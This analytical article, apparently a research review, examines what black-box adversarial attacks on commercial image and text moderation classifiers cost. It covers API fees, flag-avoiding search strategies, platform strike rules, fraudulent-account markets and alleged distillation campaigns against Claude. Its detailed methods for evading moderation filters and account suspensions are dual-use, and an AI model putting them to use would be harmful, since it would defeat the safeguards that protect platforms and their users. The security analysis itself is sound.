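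The fee also depends on what the attacker asks for. Google Cloud charges separately for each type of analysis, so labelling pictures and detecting faces in them costs $3.00 per thousand pictures. An attacker who wants to fool both the labelling and the explicit-content model pays $1.50, because Google includes the second check for free. The equivalent pair costs $2.00 at AWS. Google charges $3.50 per thousand to search the web for similar images, while Microsoft charged 10 cents per thousand in August 2026 for image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture without naming anything in it.

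Text services don't always bill by the query. Microsoft counts every 1,000 characters sent to Content Safety as one record, so 2,000 queries of 7,000 characters each cost as much as 14,000 short queries. Services built on large language models usually charge for each token (a short piece of text or a small part of a picture) in both the input and the answer. Readers then can't estimate the fee well from the number of queries unless researchers also report how long the queries and answers are.

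Sometimes the attacked business pays for the attacker's queries. If an online shop checks its customers' photographs with Rekognition, an attacker can probe the model through the shop's upload page, and Amazon bills the shop. A million such queries would add about $1,000 to the bill, which the shop may notice. If the shop has trained its own model with Amazon's tools, the attack may add nothing, because Amazon charges $4 for each hour such a model runs, however many pictures it processes.

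Stolen credentials similarly shift the fee to a victim. The attacker still has to get the credentials and risks losing them when the victim sees the charges. Rate limits can expose the theft sooner. On Google Cloud, all applications in a project share the same limit, so a fast attack through a stolen account may cause the victim's own requests to fail.

A slow attack may also outlast the model it targets. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, Amazon keeps improving its models with new training data. Changing a model also changes the boundary between its labels, so earlier measurements may mislead the search, and a finished adversarial example may stop working. Providers also withdraw functions. Amazon closed its batch moderation of images to new accounts on 30 April 2026, although recent users kept their access, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*.

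At the speeds in the table, this risk is small, since Google's customers can make even a million queries in less than ten hours. The risk is much larger on a social network. Under X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, a million queries from one account would take almost 14 months. The platform could retrain its filter several times before then, and the picture might no longer be worth posting. An attacker who needs a result within a week could make only 16,800 queries from that account, however much money they had.

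### What it costs to test attacks on live services

Researchers pay the same fees as attackers, but for many more pictures. This is why the early tests of decision-based attacks on commercial services used only three to five pictures, while Debenedetti and colleagues were able to use 200. At today's prices and 100,000 queries per picture, testing the original Boundary Attack on five pictures would cost $500 to $750. Testing it on 200 pictures within a month would cost about $13,200 at Amazon and $22,500 at Google, even with volume discounts.

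RayS needed a median of 225 queries on the commercial nudity detector. At that rate, 200 pictures would have required 45,000 queries and cost $45 to $68 at the prices quoted in 2023. The actual bill was probably higher, because difficult pictures raise the average and the researchers tested more than one attack. It would still have been far below the cost of testing the Boundary Attack on the same number of pictures.

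The larger sample makes a test's results considerably more reliable. An attack that works on only 55% of pictures would still succeed on five out of five one time in twenty. With 200 pictures, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Small samples are even less reliable for estimating the number of queries, since a few difficult pictures can account for most of the total.

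Attacks that fail are the most expensive to test because they use every query up to the cap. RayS, for example, failed on every picture in Yuan and colleagues' targeted comparison. Repeating that test on a paid service, with 200 pictures and the same cap of 5,000 queries, would take a million queries and cost $1,000 to $1,500. Researchers who want to compare a new attack with several older ones on a live service may therefore spend most of their money on the older attacks. They also may not be able to repeat the comparison later, because the provider may have changed the model.

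## What changes when rejected queries cost more than accepted ones?

On a social network, each upload that the filter rejects brings the attacker closer to losing an account. Eykholt and colleagues compare probing a model with guessing a password. Login systems lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but researchers studying attacks usually assume the attacker can query the model without limit.

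Debenedetti and colleagues describe the attacker's cost with two prices:

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

An attack that makes Q_total queries, of which the filter rejects Q_flagged, costs Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged. Here c_0 is the cost of every query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a rejected one. The ratio c_flagged ÷ c_0 determines which attack costs least. At a paid API the ratio is zero, so only Q_total matters. If the ratio is very high, the attacker can almost ignore accepted queries.

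Suppose one attack makes more queries than another but causes fewer flags. It is cheaper if the price ratio is above

break-even ratio = additional queries ÷ flagged queries avoided

For example, an attack that makes 500 more queries and avoids 50 flags is worthwhile if a flag costs more than ten ordinary queries.

### The flagged share of existing attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flags that existing decision-based attacks cause on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated a query as flagged if the classifier still gave it the picture's original label. The share of queries flagged was 50% to 54% for OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

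A rejected share of about half is to be expected from how these attacks search. Each query of a binary search tests the middle of an interval, and the boundary is about equally likely to be on either side. If the boundary is roughly flat, a small step from it in a random direction also ends up on the rejected side half the time. RayS and the Boundary Attack have higher shares because they try changes and keep only those that help. Most don't, and a failed change usually produces a picture that the filter rejects.

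An even larger share of queries would be flagged in score-based attacks. These typically start from the original picture and lower its "forbidden" score until the label changes, so nearly every query before the last is flagged. A transfer attack causes no flags during preparation if the attacker trains the surrogate on other data, but training it on the target's answers requires submitting many forbidden pictures.

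### Dropping eggs

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by searching in a different order. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. The fastest method is to start in the middle and halve the range each time, but this breaks an egg in about half the drops. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor until it breaks.

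In the attack, the floors are points on the line from an accepted picture to the original, and a broken egg is a flagged query. Suppose the attacker divides the line into 1,000 steps. A line search starts at the accepted end and moves one step at a time towards the original until the filter flags a picture. This causes one flag but takes up to 1,000 queries. In a two-stage search, the attacker moves in strides of about 32 steps until the first flag, then goes back one stride and continues in single steps until the second. A three-stage search uses strides of 100, 10 and 1.

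| Search over 1,000 steps | Maximum queries | Average queries | Average flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Three stages | about 30 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Two stages | about 63 | 33 | 1.9 |
| Line search | about 1,000 | 500 | 1 |

The averages assume that the boundary is equally likely to be at any step. A line search is then cheaper than a binary search if the price ratio is above about 120. But the attacker can also use a search with two or three stages. The three-stage search is cheaper than a binary search above a ratio of about 3, and the two-stage search is cheaper than the three-stage search above about 20. A line search is the cheapest of the four only above about 500.

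RayS can avoid some flags altogether because it doesn't need the exact distance to the boundary when it finds a better direction. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore stop the line search as soon as the distance falls below 90% of its previous value. If the filter has accepted every picture up to that point, the search causes no flag.

### What this saves under an l-infinity limit

The next table compares three versions of RayS on the ImageNet classifier, for a median perturbation of 8/255. The numbers for the two modified versions are approximate because they are calculated from the original counts and the improvement factors that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

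| Version of RayS | Flagged queries | Accepted queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244 | 84 | 328 |
| Two stages with early stopping | 138 | 77 | 215 |
| Line search with early stopping | 103 | 287 | 390 |

The two-stage version needs fewer queries of both kinds than the original, so it is cheaper whatever their relative prices. The line search needs 175 more queries than the two-stage version but triggers 35 fewer flags, so it is worthwhile if a flag costs more than five ordinary queries.

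Debenedetti and colleagues ran a test with 200 pictures on a commercial nudity detector, which rates each picture from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. RayS needed 225 queries and caused 172 flags, while the line-search version needed 311 queries but caused 79 flags.

The modified attack thus makes 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags. It is cheaper if the penalty for a flag is more than 0.92 times the price of an ordinary query. The paper reports that the modified attack makes 1.21 times as many queries in total, but its own counts give 1.38. If 1.21 were correct, the break-even ratio would be about 0.5, so the modified attack would be cheaper at even lower penalties.

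If an upload cost the attacker 0.15 cents, the price of a query to Google's service, the modified attack would be cheaper as long as a flag cost more than 0.14 cents. At seven flags per account, an account would have to cost only about one cent to reach that threshold.

Attackers can also reduce flags by using an attack that needs fewer queries. DPAttack, a label-only attack, needed a median of 39 queries on an ImageNet classifier, so it causes at most 39 flags on a typical picture, even if the filter rejects every query. RayS needed 263 queries in the same test. If 74% of them were flagged, that would be about 195 flags, and the line search with early stopping would still leave about 80. The drop in total queries since 2023 has therefore probably reduced flags by more than the modifications to RayS did.

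### The much higher price under an l2 limit

Avoiding flags is far harder in attacks that minimise the l2 distance. Efficient attacks of this kind, such as HopSkipJump, use most of their queries for single checks, which an attacker can't replace with line searches because each check has only one point to test.

OPT estimates gradients by measuring distances instead of using single checks, which made it inefficient when researchers counted all queries. But measuring distances gives the attacker more information per flagged query. A check yields one bit and is flagged half the time, so the attacker learns two bits per flag, while a line search over 1,000 steps yields about ten bits for one flag. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore returned to OPT's way of estimating gradients and also built it into HopSkipJump.

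These are the approximate numbers of queries needed to reach a median l2 distance of 10 on the ImageNet classifier:

| Attack | Flagged queries | Accepted queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT with two-stage searches | 1,216 | 22,000 |
| OPT with line searches | 686 | 1.67 million |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's gradients and line searches | 611 | 1.13 million |

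OPT originally caused five times as many flags as the original HopSkipJump, but with line searches it causes 28% fewer. The modified HopSkipJump causes fewer still, but it makes about 1,400 times as many accepted queries as the original. It makes 1.13 million additional queries to avoid 342 flags, so it breaks even when a flagged query costs about 3,300 times as much as an accepted one.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that their l2 attacks are worthwhile if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an accepted one. At that ratio, the modified HopSkipJump would cost about 80% more than the original. The break-even ratio would be near 1,000 if the modified attack avoided all flags, because it makes roughly 1,000 times as many accepted queries as the original, which makes about as many accepted queries as flagged ones. But the modified attack avoids only about a third of the flags,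 so the break-even ratio is about three times as high. Even at a ratio of 10,000, it would save only about 24% of the cost.

OPT with two-stage searches is never cheaper than HopSkipJump, which an attacker who wanted to save money would already be using, because it causes more flags and makes more accepted queries. The modified versions of OPT look much better when compared only with the original. Line searches then save money once a flagged query costs about 390 times as much as an accepted one, and two-stage searches once it costs about 3.6 times as much.

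Mathematical bounds also overstate the benefit. Debenedetti and colleagues derive convergence guarantees in which OPT's gradient estimates need fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump's, by a factor of d², where d is the number of pixel values. That factor would be more than 20 billion for a 224-by-224 colour image, but the measured advantage was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. The guarantees describe how the number of flagged queries grows as the required precision increases, and attackers stop long before this growth determines the result.

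The l2 results may not apply to real services either. The modified attacks divide a narrow interval around the current distance into 10,000 parts, which is much finer than the whole-number pixel values that services accept. Debenedetti and colleagues tested only RayS and its variant on the commercial detector.

### Adapting the search to the price ratio

Binary search suits a ratio near zero, and line search suits a very high one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026) developed attacks that take the ratio as an input. Their paper, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, is the conference version of their 2025 paper *Rewriting the Budget*. It defines c* as the full price of a flagged query, measured in accepted queries, which is one more than the price ratio above. The difference doesn't matter in practice when the ratio is large.

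Their search divides the remaining interval in the proportion 1 : c* instead of in half, with the short part at the accepted end. With 1,000 steps and a c* of 100, the first query is ten steps from the accepted end. It has a 1% chance of being flagged, at a cost of 100, and a 99% chance of being accepted, at a cost of 1, so the expected costs of the two outcomes are about the same. Ten steps remain if the query is flagged and 990 if it is accepted. The attacker keeps dividing the remaining interval this way until one step is left. The method is a binary search when c* is 1 and a line search when c* is as large as the number of steps.

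Salmani and colleagues prove that the expected cost grows no faster than c* × log(number of steps) ÷ log(c* + 1), while the cost of binary search grows with c* × log(number of steps). They also prove an upper limit of 2c* times the logarithm of the number of steps to base c* + 1, rounded up. For 1,000 steps and c* = 1,000, the limit is 2,000, compared with about 5,000 for binary search.

The expected costs of the different searches, measured in accepted queries, are approximately:

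| Search over 1,000 steps | c* = 10 | c* = 100 | c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 55 | 505 | 5,000 |
| Three stages | 41 | 280 | 2,700 |
| Two stages | 50 | 220 | 2,000 |
| Line search | 510 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Split of 1 : c* | 41 | 260 | 1,500 |

Salmani and colleagues' split does not quite minimise the expected cost, although they say it does. With a c* of 100, an ordinary two-stage search has an expected cost about 15% lower. But the new rule comes close to the best of these searches at every ratio, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a different method for each platform. In a test on 100 pictures with a c* of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new rule, somewhat less than the factor of 3.3 in the table.

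The larger improvement comes from the gradient estimates. Debenedetti and colleagues thought it would be hard to reduce the number of flagged queries here, because half of the random directions around a boundary point lead to the rejected side. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of these queries slightly into the accepted region, so most are accepted and give the attacker little information. The occasional flag is much more informative because it reveals a direction in which the boundary is unusually close, so the estimate gives flagged answers more weight.

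By their formula, an attacker facing a c* of 100 does best to move the centre until about 97% of the queries are accepted. The attacker can then make about 38 flagged and 1,230 accepted queries for the same total cost as 50 of each. If the boundary is locally flat, as the formula assumes, the gradient estimate also improves, and its squared cosine with the true gradient is about three times as high as with the even split.

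### What "up to 40%" means

The conference paper reports that, at the same total cost, the adapted attacks reduce the size of the perturbation by up to 40%, so the adversarial examples are closer to the original picture. Some reductions in the 2025 version are larger. On a vision transformer, with a c* of 1,000 and a budget worth 250,000 accepted queries, the adaptation reduced the median l2 distance from 22.5 to 10.7 for HopSkipJump and from 16.1 to 6.4 for SurFree, an attack that doesn't estimate gradients.

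A 40% smaller perturbation doesn't mean that the attack costs 40% less. One can estimate the savings by comparing budgets at which the original and adapted attacks reach similar distances. For a c* of 100, Salmani and colleagues give the following results on the same vision transformer:

| Attack | Original, budget of 15,000 | Adapted, budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 63.1 | 38.3 |
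| GeoDA | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| CGBA | 17.0 | 15.9 |

With two thirds of the budget, the adapted attacks did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests savings of at least a third. However, all of these distances are well above the benchmark of 10, so the comparison covers only the early part of an attack.

A small budget may achieve nothing if each flagged query uses up a large share of it. With a c* of 1,000 and a budget of 15,000, which allows at most 15 flagged queries, the median distance stayed at around 70 for all the attacks, adapted or not. An attacker with only one or two accounts on a platform that tolerates ten flags per account would therefore probably make almost no progress with any of these methods.

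On a ResNet-50, all four adapted attacks also outperformed the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues at very high ratios, with c* at 10,000 or 100,000, and even when only flagged queries counted. The break-even ratio of 3,300 therefore applies to a method that attackers no longer need. However, they still need a reasonable estimate of c*, which platforms don't publish.

### Is a million accepted posts worse than a hundred flags?

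Salmani and colleagues object that the earlier l2 attacks only replace one cost with another. In their example, an attacker on X uses up about 400 accounts making a million accepted queries, but only ten on the 100 flagged queries that go with them.

A million is close to the worst case, in which every line search runs through all 10,000 steps before it reaches the boundary. The median counts of Debenedetti and colleagues imply about 186,000 accepted queries per 100 flags, or 77 accounts. This is still far more than ten, so the objection would hold if attackers had to replace an account every day.

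But an attacker can use the same account for several days, and for flagged and accepted queries alike. The number of accounts they need is therefore roughly the larger of two numbers:

accounts = the larger of (flagged queries ÷ flags per account) and (all queries ÷ (posts per day × days))

Whether the objection is right depends on how long the attacker can wait. With ten flags per account, the original HopSkipJump needs 96 accounts for its 953 flags. The modified version needs 62 for its 611 flags, but at 2,400 posts a day each, those accounts take almost eight days to submit the required 1.13 million posts. Finishing in one day with the modified version takes over 470 accounts, so the original is much better for an attacker with that deadline. If the attacker has about five days, both attacks need the same number of accounts, and with more time the modified one needs fewer.

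X has since made waiting much less attractive by limiting unverified accounts to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, with smaller limits for shorter periods. heise online's *X* dates the change to after 5 May, when the old limit of 2,400 still applied to everyone. Inquirer's *X now limits free users to 50 posts a day* (2026) reported it at the end of that month. According to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*, accounts with a paid subscription are exempt, and the help page still mentions the 2,400 limit.

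Submitting the 1.13 million pictures from 62 free accounts would now take 73 days if the attacker can use replies as well as original posts, and a year with original posts alone. The line-search version of RayS is hardly affected. Because of the flags, its 311 queries on the commercial detector would need 12 accounts, which together can make 600 original posts a day.

### How high is the price ratio on real platforms?

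Debenedetti and colleagues put the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000 for platforms such as Facebook and X, on the assumption that accounts are the attacker's main expense and that an attack takes no more than a few days. The price ratio is then the number of accepted queries that would use up an account, divided by the number of flags that would do so:

price ratio = (posts per day × days of use) ÷ flags per account

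For X, the assumption is that an account survives five to ten violations. The next table shows how the ratio depends on the posting limit and on how long the attacker uses each account.

| Posts per account per day | Used for 1 day | Used for 3 days | Used for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (all accounts before May 2026) | 240–480 | 720–1,440 | 7,200–14,400 |
| 250 (free accounts, including replies) | 25–50 | 75–150 | 750–1,500 |
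| 50 (free accounts, original posts only) | 5–10 | 15–30 | 150–300 |

Under the old limit, a few days of use gives a ratio of around 1,000. To reach 10,000, the attacker would have to use each account for three to six weeks, which contradicts the assumption of a short attack. Under the new limit, the ratio for a free account over three days is between 15 and 150. The 2023 estimate is therefore too high for free accounts on X today. It may still be roughly right for paid accounts, but the subscription fee makes each one more expensive.

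The estimate for Facebook has a weaker basis. Debenedetti and colleagues infer that users can upload thousands of harmless pictures without raising suspicion, because an album can hold 1,000 photographs. But the size of an album doesn't show how many uploads Facebook tolerates. With seven flags per account, a ratio of 1,000 accepted pictures per flag would mean 7,000 accepted pictures from one account, enough to fill seven albums. A ratio of 10,000 would fill 70 albums. The pictures would also be nearly identical, which might itself raise suspicion.

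Facebook's penalties for violations are better documented. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, the first counted violation, or strike, usually brings a warning, and the second to sixth restrict certain features. The seventh blocks the user from creating content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and each later one for 30 days.

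On Facebook, the first few flags carry little penalty and later ones delay the attacker for longer and longer, whereas the two-price model gives every flag the same cost. An attacker also keeps an account after the seventh strike, although the earlier estimate of 25 accounts for RayS and 12 for its line-search version assumes the attacker loses it then. Keeping each account until the tenth strike would reduce those numbers to 18 and 8, but the attacker would have to wait through 11 days of blocks on each account.

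Meta's newer page *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, suggests stricter treatment, since the company may remove an account or impose further 30-day restrictions after five strikes. At five flags per account, RayS would need 35 accounts and the modified version 16. The modified version thus needs a little less than half as many accounts under all three assumptions, so the threshold changes how many accounts each attack needs but hardly affects which one is better.

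The type of content matters more, because Meta may disable an account after a single violation if the content is severe enough, such as child sexual exploitation. An attacker who tried to get such a picture past the filter could lose an account with every flag. Meta also tries to disable accounts that people create to get around its restrictions as soon as it becomes aware of them, so an attacker with several linked accounts might lose them all at once. In both cases, the attacker loses much more than a seventh of an account per flag.

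Other rules reduce the penalty for flagged queries. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, several removals may count as one strike if Meta removes the content at once without notifying the user each time. Meta doesn't count strikes for some kinds of violation, and all strikes expire after a year. The number of flagged queries in an experiment is therefore only a rough guide to the number of strikes on the platform.

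Companies also change these rules for reasons that have little to do with adversarial examples. In February 2023, a few months before Debenedetti and colleagues made their estimate, Meta raised the number of strikes that lead to a penalty. It presented the change in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) as a response to concerns about proportionality from its Oversight Board and others. According to Silicon Republic, Meta reasoned that heavier penalties from the seventh strike would guide well-intentioned users while still removing "bad actors". The change also let attackers accumulate more flags before being penalized.

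Uncertainty about this ratio matters little for attackers working under an l-infinity limit. The two-stage version of RayS costs less than the original at any ratio, and the line search becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 5, which even a free account on X reaches within a day. For l2 attacks, the difference between a ratio of 15 and one of 10,000 matters greatly because it determines how many accepted queries the attacker should make to avoid one flag. No platform's published rules are enough to determine the ratio.

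## What does an additional account cost?

If an attack uses up 25 accounts, those accounts cost $2.50 in total at ten cents each, or $250 at ten dollars each. Researchers have studied the markets for fraudulent accounts since 2012, and most of the prices they found for new accounts are well under a dollar. But these prices leave out several things an attacker has to pay for.

### Why limits per account depend on the price of an account

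A limit on posts or violations per account determines only how many Sybil accounts an attacker needs, so it is weak if another account costs almost nothing.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed this problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks protect a file by keeping copies on several computers, but the copies don't help if one participant holds them all under different names.

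A network without a trusted authority can try to tell participants apart by giving each of them a task that takes resources, such as a computational puzzle. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can pass as ρ participants. The network must test everyone at the same time to hold the attacker to that number, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same equipment to create any number of identities. If the network instead admits newcomers when q participants vouch for them, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as they like.

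Douceur concludes that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that certifies identities. The alternatives would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to be tested at the same time.

A social network or cloud provider is a central authority, but it usually doesn't know who its users are. Most platforms send a code to a phone number, and so rely on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. This resembles Douceur's one-after-another test, because a user needs the number only until the code arrives. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study of fraudulent Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, reports that abusers had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for honest users.

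### The Cambridge price index

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of passing this phone check. Sellers with large stocks of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive the code and pass it on to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, presents the research behind the index.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. For each combination of country and platform, a script collects the price and the number of verifications for sale. When the index started in July 2024, it covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. The platforms include Amazon Web Services and OpenAI as well as social networks, so the index is also relevant to attacks on paid services.

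The next table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last two columns use these prices to estimate the cost of accounts for the earlier test on the commercial nudity detector, in which RayS would have used up 25 accounts and its flag-avoiding variant 12.

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | 25 accounts | 12 accounts |
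|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $123 | $59 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $81 | $39 |
| United States | $0.26 | $6.50 | $3.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.50 | $1.20 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $2.00 | $0.96 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

An attacker testing a social network's filter can usually ignore the expensive countries, since an account registered in one country works in another. The index contains some evidence for this. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The large social networks also have some of the lowest worldwide average prices in the index, at 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X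 and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok, compared with 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

For the same reason, a law in one country may do little to protect platforms elsewhere. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers because Russia had banned registrations by third parties. At the average prices above, a buyer who switched to British numbers would pay two cents more. In April 2025, Britain had passed its own law against SIM farms, the large collections of SIM cards that sellers use.

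These averages weight each price by the number of verifications offered at that price. If sellers offer 900 verifications at 8 cents and 100 at a dollar, the weighted average is 17 cents, while the unweighted average of the two prices is 54 cents. The method is sensible for someone who can buy from any seller, but it uses advertised stock rather than sales. Advertised stock may also overstate supply, because a seller can offer the same SIM card for hundreds of platforms.

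An advertised verification may also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block. If buyers had to pay 8 cents for every attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost about 38 cents at the first seller and about 9 at the second.

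### Earlier prices

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). They also noted advertised prices for other services, which they didn't test. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), by Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, reports the Google study. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces.

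| Study | What was for sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | New Twitter account | median 4 cents |
| 2013 | Facebook account without phone verification | 10 cents |
| 2013 | Facebook account with phone verification | 45 cents to $1.50 |
| 2013 | Phone verification alone | 10 to 25 cents |
| 2014 | Google account with phone verification | 8.5 to 50 cents |
| 2024 | Account on X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok or YouTube | median $157 |

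Of the 2013 prices, only those for phone verifications are directly comparable with the Cambridge figures. A verification cost 10 to 15 cents in bulk and 25 cents in smaller orders, about the same as a British or American one twelve years later. After inflation, passing a phone check has probably become cheaper, although the 2013 prices come from a few advertisements.

The marketplaces behind the 2024 median advertise accounts by subject, in 211 categories, and many buyers presumably want an existing audience. Someone who only wants to upload test pictures doesn't need one, so the median doesn't show that accounts have become thousands of times more expensive. The average asking price was about $1,700, more than ten times the median, so a small number of very expensive accounts make up most of the market's $64 million total.

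The older studies also show that verification makes accounts more expensive. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Phone verification made Facebook accounts at least four times as expensive.

Phone checks become less effective when numbers are easy to get. The price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% while abusers had access to free internet phone numbers. It recovered, rising 43–67% from its low point, after Google restricted the phone carriers that abusers used most. The effect of free phone numbers on Google fits Douceur's 2002 warning that systems relying on identities issued by someone else could lose their protection through apparently unrelated changes.

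### What the price of a verification leaves out

A usable account takes more than verification by text message. Paid services require a payment method, and reusing one lets a provider connect the accounts. Some services also ask for an identity document.

Network addresses add to the cost, because a platform can notice when many accounts share one. The slides from the Google study list a price of $250 a month for 15,000 to 30,000 addresses. That works out to 25 cents per account for an attacker with 1,000 accounts, but about $21 per account for an attacker with 12. At that price, the addresses for a small attack would cost far more than the phone checks.

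Older accounts sell for more because platforms suspend new accounts more quickly. The Twitter accounts bought for the 2013 study had a median age of 31 days. An attacker who creates accounts can avoid this premium by letting them age, but the delay matters if the attack has a deadline.

The risk of early closure can outweigh all of these. In the 2014 study, Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 purchased accounts within a month. In 2013, with the researchers' help, Twitter closed 95% of the fraudulent accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including unsold ones. Prices hardly changed, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived. At the median price of 4 cents, a working account would then have cost 40 cents.

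A second verification can also close an account long after the sale, because the buyer may lack access to the phone number or email address used to confirm it. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts in the 2013 study came with the password for the email address used to confirm them. Thomas and colleagues (2013) therefore recommend asking suspicious users to confirm again, which is easy for most honest users.

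### Cost per usable query

The price of an account is easier to compare with a service's fee after dividing it by the number of queries the account makes:

cost per usable query = spending on accounts ÷ usable queries made before closure

Accounts that never work add to the attacker's spending but contribute no usable queries, meaning queries whose answers help the attack. Suppose an attacker buys ten accounts for ten cents each. Four fail immediately and the other six make 50 usable queries each, so the attacker pays $1 for 300 queries, or 0.33 cents per query. Leaving out the money spent on the four failed accounts would give 0.2 cents.

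The detector flagged 172 of RayS's 225 queries in the test, which implies about nine queries per account on a platform that closes accounts after seven flags. At 8 cents per account, each query costs about 0.87 cents. The flag-avoiding variant makes about 28 queries per account, at 0.29 cents each. Both cost more per query than Google's list price of 0.15 cents, even though the platform doesn't charge for queries. The total is still only about $2 per picture for RayS and $1 for the variant.

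If the attacker uses the seller whose verifications worked 21% of the time and pays for failures, the totals rise to about $9.50 and $4.60. The ratio between the two attacks stays the same, but the variant saves about $5 per picture instead of $1, so it is more worth the time needed to program it.

Many accounts have no fixed number of queries before closure. If each query has the same chance h of getting an account closed, a working account makes 1/h queries on average. With a price of p per account and a share s that works, the formula becomes

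cost per usable query = p × h ÷ s

With p at 8 cents and h at 1%, a query costs 0.09 cents if 90% of accounts work and 0.38 cents if 21% do. A platform can raise the cost by making accounts more expensive, rejecting more of them at registration or closing them sooner, for example by monitoring earlier queries. Doubling the chance of closure raises this cost as much as doubling the price of an account.

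### 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges

The best-known figures for the use of many accounts against an AI service come from Anthropic, which says it was the target. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its Claude language models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic alleges that the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

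This averages about 670 exchanges per account, but the campaigns differed greatly. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the other two companies' accounts averaged about 550 to 570.

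The average of 670 queries per account doesn't show how many an account could make before Anthropic closed it. Some accounts may still have been open when Anthropic counted them. The accused companies also allegedly used commercial proxy services, which resell access to models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Those accounts therefore made more queries than Anthropic attributes to the campaigns, and the reseller could divide the cost of the accounts among all its customers.

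The 24,000 accounts also don't show how many an attacker needs to get around a rate limit, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and these companies would have needed indirect access even for a few queries.

The allegation is detailed, but Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on AI chips. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. CNN had asked all three for comment when it published Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026). TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none had publicly responded by the time it was published.

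Anthropic has since made larger allegations. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026 that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

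| Anthropic's allegation | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, three companies | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| June 2026, Alibaba | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| September 2026, Alibaba | over 3,500 | over 151 million | about 43,000 |

The last ratio is uncertain because reports differ on how many exchanges the 3,500 accounts made. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that they made all 151 million. The Straits Times links the accounts to the busiest day, when Anthropic counted nearly three million exchanges, or about 860 per account. The two Alibaba allegations also cover overlapping periods, so adding their totals may count some exchanges twice.

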